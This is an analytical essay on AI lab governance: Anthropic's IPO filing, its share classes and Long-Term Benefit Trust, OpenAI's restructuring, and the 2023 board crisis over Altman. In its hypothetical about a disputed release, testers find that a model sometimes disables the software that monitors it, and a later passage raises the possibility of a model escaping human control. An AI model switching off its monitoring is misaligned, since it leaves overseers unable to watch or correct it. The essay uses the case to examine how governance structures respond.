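Anthropic told investors that it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would identify every dangerous capability, according to NPR. In a draft of the filing, summarised in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic acknowledged that safety research has unclear returns and competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. It also warned that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive.

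These passages help Anthropic legally because a company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue for hiding it. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to include anything that might go wrong. But the warnings could also make safety spending easier to defend, because shareholders who bought after reading them can hardly claim that a delay surprised them.

The closest thing to a published figure for Anthropic's safety spending is in a September blog post, where the company said that safety received 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development during one sample week in July. Safety's share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out. Applying the 6% share to the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimated for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 gives about $356 million for safety. That is a very rough guess, because it applies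 one week's share to six months and relies on Anthropic's own definition of safety work.

### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Several of the companies that Anthropic has promised to pay also own part of it.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Ownership of Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | About $114.5 billion through July 2033 | 13.4%, after buying about $10 billion of shares at the listing |
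| Amazon | $110 billion through April 2036 | 14.6%, from earlier investments |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion through May 2033 | Bought shares in the private sale |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Not among the buyers in the private sale |

IBTimes UK reported the commitments, and Zinner reported the ownership details. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC also bought shares in the private sale. All the buyers received shares without a vote on general matters, so any influence has to come from their contracts.

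Those contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. This gives Anthropic a reason to deploy chips on schedule, though not necessarily to release a model. Zinner points out that having such rights isn't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

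A supplier can both lose and gain from a delay. Google's stake in Anthropic is worth about $200 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a delay that lowers the share price by 5% would cost Google about $10 billion on paper. But Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic and could win some of its customers during the delay, and Google collects its cloud payments whether or not there is one. SpaceX is in a similar position because it owns xAI, which also competes with Anthropic.

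Suppliers probably have the most power when a lab has no other supplier to turn to. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that Altman once acknowledged OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Anthropic has contracts with more suppliers, but Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the computing capacity it wants.

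### What a six-week delay costs

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week, or $7.8 billion in six weeks. If it released a new model six weeks late, it would lose only the additional revenue that model would have brought in, because customers would keep paying for the existing models.

Suppose the new model would have raised revenue by 20%, or about $1.55 billion over six weeks. Some customers will postpone their projects and pay for the same work later. If they account for 60% of the extra revenue, Anthropic receives $930 million six weeks late. At 10% annual interest, the delay costs it about $11 million.

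Anthropic loses the other 40%, or $620 million, because customers use a rival's model or drop their plans. Some may also move their existing work to the rival and stay there. If customers who provide 2% of Anthropic's revenue leave for a year, it loses another $1.3 billion.

| Effect of the delay | Revenue affected | Cost to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers who wait | $930 million | About $11 million in interest |
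| New business that Anthropic never gets | $620 million | $620 million in revenue |
| Existing customers who leave for a year | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion in revenue |

The six-week delay costs Anthropic about $2 billion in revenue, and somewhat less in profit because the company also spends less on serving customers. About two-thirds of the loss comes from existing customers who are assumed to leave. If rivals delayed their models too, most of those customers would have no reason to switch, and the delay would cost far less.

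Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers had no long-term contract, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Many customers could therefore cut their spending at short notice, even though Anthropic is committed to its suppliers for years.

### Share prices and safety news

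Tallarita told NPR that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. Founders who control the votes can ignore that pressure for longer than most managers. But Dana Brakman Reiser, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, thinks a plunging share price would put huge pressure on a listed public benefit corporation, whatever its governance (Head Topics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*). Allbirds, for instance, gave up its public benefit status in 2026, when it switched from shoes to AI computing after a long decline in its share price.

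A modest fall in its share price wouldn't make it much harder for Anthropic to raise money. To raise $20 billion, it would have to issue about 241 million new shares at $83 each, or about 263 million at $76. The extra 22 million shares are only about 0.1% of the company. The pressure would be much greater if the price halved just as Anthropic needed $100 billion to pay its suppliers.

In Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market, its share price moved sharply on two days with safety news. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reported that the shares fell below the $83 offer price before trading opened on 24 November. They dropped as low as $76 by midday. Axios published its report about employees' fears over unreleased models the same day, but the timing alone does not show that the report frightened investors.

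Investors had many other reasons to sell. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* describes a wider fall in technology shares and worries about rising interest rates. A filing the night before showed that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had each sold more than $280 million of shares. Nvidia had also just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and he favours the freely downloadable models that compete with Anthropic's. One investor quoted in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) thought the offering was too expensive. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause.

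On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called the delay very substantial, since the leading American labs were rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% that day, so the delay apparently did not lead investors to lower the price, or at least not enough to outweigh other influences on it.

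But investors may not have been rewarding the delay either. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the shares were recovering from the previous week's slide, and Reuters had reported that Anthropic was about to make an announcement on encryption. Amodei also called for laws that would slow down every lab, which investors could have seen as good for Anthropic whatever they thought of its delay.

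A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies in the minutes after many safety announcements. Even then, it would measure only how investors expected the announcements to affect profits. Delaying a new model could raise the share price because investors thought the delay would prevent an accident, or because they took it as a sign that the model was very powerful.

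### When investors favour safety

Investors can have financial reasons to want more safety spending. Accidents lead to lawsuits, and Anthropic has warned that damage caused by its models could leave it with immense liabilities. Shareholders lose money if the company has to pay. But they can't lose more than their shares are worth, so they have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. If a company worth $1.5 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose at most $1.5 trillion and other people bear the remaining $3.5 trillion.

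Safety can also attract customers. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its work on safety (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). This argument is more convincing for failures that hurt the customer, such as a model leaking files or deleting a database, than for dangers that fall on everyone else. A bank may pay for a model that never leaks its data, but it has little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon.

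The strongest financial case for caution applies to investors who own a little of everything. Suppose a pension fund owns a 1% stake in Anthropic, worth $15 billion, and 1% of all other listed companies, which are worth $70 trillion in total. If a hurried release raised Anthropic's value by 5%, the fund would gain $750 million. If the release caused a disaster that lowered the value of the other companies by 10%, the fund would lose $70 billion. It should oppose the release if the chance of such a disaster is above about 1.1%. A founder whose whole fortune is in Anthropic might accept a much higher risk.

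Diversified investors also gain less from a race between labs, because a fund with equal stakes in two competitors gains little when one takes customers from the other. Hart and Zingales argue that managers who serve such owners may avoid wasteful rivalry, but may also stop competing on price without making an illegal agreement.

Many diversified investors also own the chipmakers and cloud companies that profit from rapid AI development. They may give more weight to those gains than to a small chance of disaster. At several labs, they also have too few votes to enforce any demands.

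### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders of ordinary listed companies can put proposals to a vote, but the results usually don't bind the board. American rules let companies exclude proposals about their ordinary business, unless the proposals raise a significant policy issue. Hart and Zingales recall that in 1951 a court allowed the bus company Greyhound to exclude a proposal to desegregate its buses.

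Shareholders have voted on proposals about AI at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet. In December 2023 about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft supported a request from the investment firm Arjuna Capital for a report on the risk that generative AI would spread false information. Similar proposals won less than a fifth of the votes at Meta and Alphabet in 2024. In December 2024 over a third of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal about how the company obtained data to train its AI.

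The results at Meta and Alphabet understate outside shareholders' support for the proposals, because the founders hold most of the votes. Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, so if he opposes a proposal and it still wins 17% of all votes, about 44% of the other votes supported it (17 of 39 percentage points). Microsoft has no founder with that much control, so its results are easier to interpret.

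These votes are weak evidence of whether investors would accept slower AI development, because the proposals asked for reports, which cost the companies very little. A proposal to delay a profitable model would be a far better test, but shareholders at these companies don't appear to have voted on one.

Anthropic's public investors could not win such a vote without the founders. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who helps oversee the city workers' pension funds, objects to this. In an article carried by Head Topics, he said that a public benefit corporation could in theory strike the right balance between safety and growth, but complained that Anthropic's structure offers "no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism".

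Levine exaggerates when he says that the founders keep full power, because the trust elects most of the directors. But the trustees don't answer to public shareholders either, so Anthropic's structure protects it as much from a pension fund that wants slower releases as from investors who want faster ones. Levine's funds can publish their objections or sell their shares. If they own $2 million worth, they can also sue, but they would have to persuade a judge that the directors had got the balance wrong.

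## Charters, trusts and nonprofit control

A pension fund that sued Anthropic for neglecting its public purpose would probably lose. Delaware law lets directors decide how to weigh that purpose against profit, and gives them the same latitude if another shareholder complains that they were too cautious.

### What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation

Delaware's statute sets no weights for the interests that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance. Directors meet this duty if they inform themselves, have no disqualifying conflict of interest and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

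If a board reads its safety team's test results, it can give up $2 billion of revenue for six more weeks of work on a model or release the model on time, and a shareholder who objects will have almost no legal case either way.

Few people can bring such a case. Shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. OpenAI isn't listed, so its shareholders would need the full 2%, which was worth about $10 billion at the $500 billion valuation it had when it restructured in October 2025. The people the public benefit is supposed to help can't sue over the balance. A hospital whose computers an AI model damaged might sue for the damage, but it couldn't argue that the directors had neglected their charter.

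Under the statute, owning shares also doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest when striking the balance. So Dario Amodei can vote on whether to delay a model even though his stake in Anthropic is worth about $20 billion.

The reporting duty is light too. At least every two years, the company must tell its shareholders what it did for the public benefit, which standards it used to measure this and how well it thinks it did. It chooses the standards and needs no outside audit unless its charter requires one. An AI lab could fill the report with medical discoveries and say little about the risks of its unreleased models. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes two scholars who differ on how much this matters. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University worries that people in Silicon Valley may not even ask the right questions about public benefit. Stavros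 Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects investors' questions to make a listed company disclose more than it otherwise would.

Being a public benefit corporation probably helps most when somebody tries to buy the company. Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter, which was so far above the company's estimated value that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they distrusted him. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have considered what he planned to do with the company. Such directors could also reject the bidder in Hart and Zingales' example, who buys a clean company to make it dirty.

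Shareholders can vote to give up a company's status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware required a two-thirds majority for this until 2020 and now requires only a simple majority, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold.

### OpenAI's capped profit and its nonprofit board

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit kept control and capped what investors could earn. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits, under a structure Sam Altman had helped design. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

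The cap also reduced what investors stood to gain from winning a race. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $5 billion, the nonprofit would have received the other $4 billion. Since the restructuring, an investor with a stake worth $5 billion can keep all of it.

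OpenAI's nonprofit is a mission guardian, a person or body with the power to put a company's mission ahead of its investors' returns. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that OpenAI tried to curb its guardians' power in 2025 but struggled because Delaware and California regulate the nonprofit as a charity. State attorneys general can go to court to protect a charity's assets, so OpenAI needed the two states to accept its plan.

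### What the October 2025 restructuring changed

The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation can appoint all of the company's directors and veto major transactions, as Fried and Reiter describe. Its Safety and Security Committee can block any company action related to safety and security. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in 2024.

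The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI made several commitments:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors would consider only the mission and leave shareholders' returns aside.
- The committee could require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own rules would allow the release.
- Kolter would sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, although he could observe the company's board meetings.
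- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including him, would hold no seat on the company's board.
- Delaware's attorney general would get advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

The first commitment goes well beyond ordinary public-benefit law because it removes profit from what directors must weigh. It still doesn't specify how much they should spend on safety. A director who cares only about the mission might believe that an early release serves it, perhaps because a more careless lab would otherwise win the customers. People can also disagree about what counts as a safety question. Halting a release plainly does, but giving a product team the chips that safety researchers wanted could pass for ordinary business.

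The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness. According to Fried and Reiter, in the spring of 2026 the Foundation had put all but one of its directors on the company's board, so at most one member of the committee could have lacked a seat there. The others might hear in one meeting how much revenue a new model should bring in, and decide in the next whether to block it. They would at least know the company well, which outside directors often don't.

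Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, tried to undo the restructuring in court. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had broken a promise to run OpenAI as a charity. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. OpenAI kept its new structure. The court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise, so the case does little to settle whether a donor who sued in time could hold a lab to its founding mission. The two attorneys general remain the outsiders best placed to enforce that mission.

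### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic has been a company with shareholders from the start, so its founders could decide how much power to give an overseeing body. They gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust less power than OpenAI's nonprofit has. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. A spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. NDTV Profit reads the 2026 prospectus the same way. The trust can only choose directors, who can then dismiss the chief executive.

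Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
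| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing | Yes |

Four of the seven founders can direct the group's 50.1% of the vote on most matters. If fewer than four agree, the founders' votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If three founders voted for a proposal, three voted against and one abstained, the other shareholders would in effect decide.

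The founders can keep control after giving away 98% of their shares, so they won't lose it by fulfilling their pledge to donate 80% of their wealth. The remaining 2% would be about 4.8 million shares each, worth roughly $400 million at the offer price.

The founders' special share begins to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. The company then waits another 450 days before cancelling it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, so the process takes about 18 months. The trust would keep its seats, and ordinary shareholders would then elect the other directors. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a hostile investor could contest only about a third of the seats each year.

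### The seventh director

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority of its board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked whether this gave the trust the control it had been promised and answered "Kinda". The trust fills only three of the seven seats alone, though NPR also credits it with four. The founders' votes decide three more. The trust nominates the seventh director, but Ortutay reports that nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

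Nasdaq rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because a single body, the trust, has power over most of its board, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. As a result, the chief executive's sister has a say over the trust's most important nominee. The arrangement restrains both the trust and the founders, who can't install a seventh director whom the trust hasn't nominated.

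The trustees' backgrounds also matter because they must choose directors who will recognise a dangerous model. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. A fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed in October. None of the four works in AI alignment, though in 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in that field. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be a little harsh, because trustees can take technical advice, but they would probably get much of it from the company they oversee.

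### How Anthropic's trust can be ended

Anthropic said in 2023 that, as a failsafe, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic didn't publish the percentages.

Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch. In May 2026, before the prospectus appeared, they wrote that it would deter the trustees from harming investors the way OpenAI's board nearly harmed its investors in 2023 and the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's harmed its owner, Unilever. They also accepted that it made the trustees more likely to do too little for the mission.

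The prospectus appears to have changed who can end the trust. NPR reports that ending it now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Under the earlier arrangement, enough investors could have ended the trust even if some founders objected, but now any one founder can block that. The trustees therefore have much less reason to fear investors than Fried and Reiter assumed, and more reason to keep the founders happy.

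NPR doesn't say whether the founders' 50.1% counts towards the majority vote. If it does, the seven founders can win the vote without anyone else, as long as they agree. But thezvi, who read the filing closely, says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Reuters' *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) also described a plan for employees' shares to break ties on some issues. These accounts make it more likely that the founders need support from staff, but they don't settle how much.

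### A disputed release at each company

Imagine that a lab plans to release a model on 1 March. On 19 February its testers find that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. The safety team asks for two more months, and the chief executive refuses.

At OpenAI, the team could take its findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which could meet within a day or two and block the release without dismissing anyone. Investors couldn't replace the committee's members, because the Foundation's board chooses both them and its own successors. Altman sits on that board but has only one vote. If he persuaded most of the other directors that the committee was wrong, they could appoint new members within days.

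If the committee allowed the release, the safety team would have few options. The company's board could still intervene, but it consists mostly of the same people. An attorney general could ask a court for an urgent order, but would have to learn of the problem first and then persuade a judge that OpenAI was breaking the law or its commitments. That could easily take until after 1 March.

At Anthropic, managers decide on releases under the board's supervision. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trust could ask its three directors to press for a delay, but they would need a fourth vote to order one. The three directors elected by the founders' votes would probably support the chief executive, so the seventh director would decide.

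If the seventh director also wanted to release the model, the trust couldn't do much. It could replace its own three directors, but they already agree with it. It couldn't remove the seventh without the committee's consent, which the founders could withhold indefinitely. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees would have to go through the effort of removing directors and "may not be able to remove a majority".

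If the seventh director wanted a delay, the board could order it at once and dismiss Amodei if he ignored the order. The founders couldn't remove the seventh director alone, but they could try to end the trust. Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting, and a listed company usually needs several weeks to prepare the documents, so the founders probably couldn't end the trust by 1 March.

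If the seventh board seat were empty, the vote would be tied three to three. Under Delaware law a tied motion normally fails, so the board couldn't order a delay and managers could release the model. If Anthropic's rules required the board to approve each release, a tie would block it. A lab that wants a cautious default could therefore require board approval for its most dangerous models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
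| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can overrule the chief executive | The Safety and Security Committee or the company's board | Four of seven directors |
| Who can replace them | The Foundation's board | The trust for three, shareholders for three, and the trust and committee together for the seventh |
| Time needed to block the release | A day or two | A day or two, if four directors agree |
| Time needed to overcome the block | Days, if the Foundation's board agrees | Probably several weeks, by ending the trust |

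The times are rough estimates, based on how quickly boards can usually meet and how much notice shareholders must get. OpenAI's overseers can stop a model more directly than Anthropic's trust can, because they don't have to persuade a director whom the founders helped choose. But OpenAI's chief executive needs to persuade only one group, most of whom he already works with on the company's board, while an Anthropic founder who wanted to remove the trust would need the support of six colleagues and a shareholder vote.

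### Could founders and staff overrule the trustees?

Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who worried about the size of employees' stakes, described a hypothetical fight at Anthropic over whether to delay an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. He told NPR that the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". This would require all seven founders to agree, the alliance to have enough votes, and the staff to want the release.

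Requiring all seven founders to agree before ending the trust offers more protection than it may seem to. If each founder had a 90% chance of wanting to end it and they all decided independently, all seven would agree only about 48% of the time. They don't decide independently, though. They left OpenAI together and have stayed together for five years, so they may well agree. But whether a model could escape human control is the kind of question that might divide them.

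The number of votes the founders need depends on which shares count. If their 50.1% counts, they don't need the staff. If only Class A shares count, the staff probably couldn't give them a majority. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. About a third belong to the fund, Google and Amazon and presumably carry no vote, which leaves about 11 billion. Financial Express lists about 1.7 billion shares for the seven founders, or 15% of the remaining votes. Even if employees turned all 2.8 billion of their options and promised shares into stock, they and the founders would together have only about a third of the votes. That excludes other shares staff already own, but even with those, the founders would probably still need outside investors.

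Tallarita's scenario fits best if employees vote through their Class E shares, whose votes depend on charitable pledges. An employee who pledged 400,000 shares would have about 40 times the influence of one who pledged 10,000. The alliance would depend on the Anthropic employees who pledged the most, and they might be the hardest to recruit for an attack on the trust because many of them worry a lot about dangerous AI.

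The founders could often get their way without ending the trust, and so avoid a public fight that could alarm customers, regulators and the company's own safety researchers. In the disputed release, they needed only the seventh director's vote. Tallarita is therefore right about who has power at Anthropic, but the founders are unlikely to use it through the alliance he describes. They are more likely to turn down candidates for the seventh seat until the trust nominates somebody agreeable.

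The trustees may also give in before anyone threatens them. If they know the founders could end the trust, they may choose directors who won't provoke a fight, and outsiders would see only a board that rarely disagrees. So far, there is no public sign that the founders and the trust have clashed over a release.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation shouldn't control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without an agreement. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which brought the lab even closer to Google's products.

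DeepMind's founders had little leverage because Google already owned the company and was paying for its research. Anthropic's founders wrote their mission into its charter while they still controlled the company, and investors who disliked the terms could invest elsewhere.

If Google DeepMind's safety team objected to a model's release, Demis Hassabis, the lab's chief executive, could delay it. Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, could overrule him. Alphabet's directors could overrule Pichai. They answer to shareholders, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the shareholder votes. Any of these people may care about safety, but none has the job of putting it ahead of profit.

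Mark Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and its controlling shareholder, so directors who ordered him to hold back a model could lose their seats at the next election. Anthropic's founders have a similar majority of the general vote, but The Straits Times notes that their structure spreads the power beyond the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He has to persuade three of the other six founders before he can use the majority, and even then he can't replace the trust's directors. Because Zuckerberg doesn't need anyone's agreement, Meta's caution depends heavily on his judgment, although he could also order a costly delay without fearing for his job.

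xAI didn't announce that it had given up its public-benefit status in 2024, and CNBC reported the change only in August 2025. Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission during most of that time. The status may not have restrained xAI much while it lasted, since Musk controlled the company and directors of public benefit corporations have so much discretion. Now that xAI belongs to SpaceX, he could still delay a dangerous model whenever he liked, but neither the directors nor the other shareholders could remove him if he refused.

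## What boards and guardians did when safety was at issue

Directors and trustees rarely use their powers where outsiders can see them. OpenAI's board did in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then agreed within five days to reinstate him. Several participants have since described the episode under oath for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, so its causes are now easier to judge.

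### Five days in November 2023

Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. With Sutskever's vote, the independents had a majority.

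Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported from the trial that Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said he had thought dismissal was the right response. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

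At noon on Friday 17 November, the directors other than Brockman told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. OpenAI (2023) announced that the nonprofit's board had made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, learned of the decision minutes beforehand. The board had also removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay on as president. Fortune (2023) reported that he quit within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) soon reported three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

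Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them that letting the company die could not be their duty. Fried and Reiter quote one director's reply that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Sutskever remembered Toner saying something like this. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were definitely not such circumstances.

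Toner's answer was consistent with what OpenAI had told its investors. The company had advised every investor to view the money "in the spirit of a donation" and said that its mission took precedence over profit. But destroying the company would make AI safer only if its staff and technology didn't move somewhere else.

Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). There were also talks about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Anthropic was excited at first, but the companies did not merge.

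On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch. The four remaining directors told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, together with colleagues from OpenAI.

On Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed the letter threatening to follow them, by Fried and Reiter's count. Fan and Nguyen give a lower figure, probably because signatures kept arriving. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

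The directors held out through Tuesday and announced on Wednesday 22 November that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman didn't get his board seat back until March 2024. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* includes a description of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as instrumental in both the reinstatement and the choice of the new board.

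The old board had, to the end, the legal power to keep Altman out. If it had used that power, it would have controlled a company with very few staff, while Microsoft would have employed the people who knew how to build the models.

### How far safety explains the dismissal

The board did not mention a safety problem in its announcement. On the Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices and came from a breakdown in communication. On the Monday Shear wrote that he had checked before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for OpenAI and found, according to a summary the company published in March 2024, that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety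 or the pace of development.

These denials carry some weight, especially Shear's, because the directors who dismissed Altman had just hired Shear. But Lightcap wanted Altman back, and OpenAI never published WilmerHale's full report.

The directors' own accounts are mostly about honesty as well. McCauley described "buckets of concerns": that Altman resisted oversight, that he lied, and that senior leaders were complaining about him. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner cited a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). The board also did not know in advance that OpenAI would launch ChatGPT.

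Some of the alleged lies, however, concerned safety. OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed risky releases. Murati said Altman was untruthful about whether a new model needed the panel's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Sutskever's memo included the episode, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo. He admitted in his deposition that he had heard about it from Murati, had not asked Kwon about it, and did not know whether the panel had reviewed the model. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes another case, in which a version of GPT-4 went into use in India before the panel had assessed it.

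The evidence therefore supports a limited claim about safety. The directors thought they could not rely on what Altman told them, and without reliable information they could not oversee safety or anything else. McCauley made this connection when she testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing as the stakes were about to get much higher. The idea that the directors thought a particular model was dangerous, or wanted OpenAI to slow down, is an inference from their backgrounds and from press reports of a struggle between cautious and commercial factions. Fried and Reiter rely on those reports when they write that safety apparently motivated the decision, at least in part.

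The independent directors may also have been protecting their majority. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her removal with Altman and supported it at least at one point. If she had left and nobody had replaced her, three insiders would have outnumbered the two remaining independents. That gave the independents a reason to act while they still had her vote, although no director is known to have cited it.

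Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He also learned from it to regard second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". The board had a serious complaint, but much of the written evidence came from one executive, Murati, and within three days she had signed a letter demanding that the board resign.

### Why the staff signed

The letter looks like a staff vote for speed and money over caution. Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a reported valuation of about $86 billion, up from $29 billion earlier that year, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the old price could expect almost $3 million from the sale. The superstakeholder argument, that staff who own shares will put profit first, relies heavily on this episode.

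But people who signed have given other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, thought Altman's return was the best way to keep the company from disintegrating, according to a press report reposted by Sarkari Forms. She told the jury that she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would care even less about safety. Murati thought Altman had undermined her but backed his return because she believed the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Sutskever gave a similar reason for signing. He also said that on the Saturday after the dismissal he had not been worried about losing his equity, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth.

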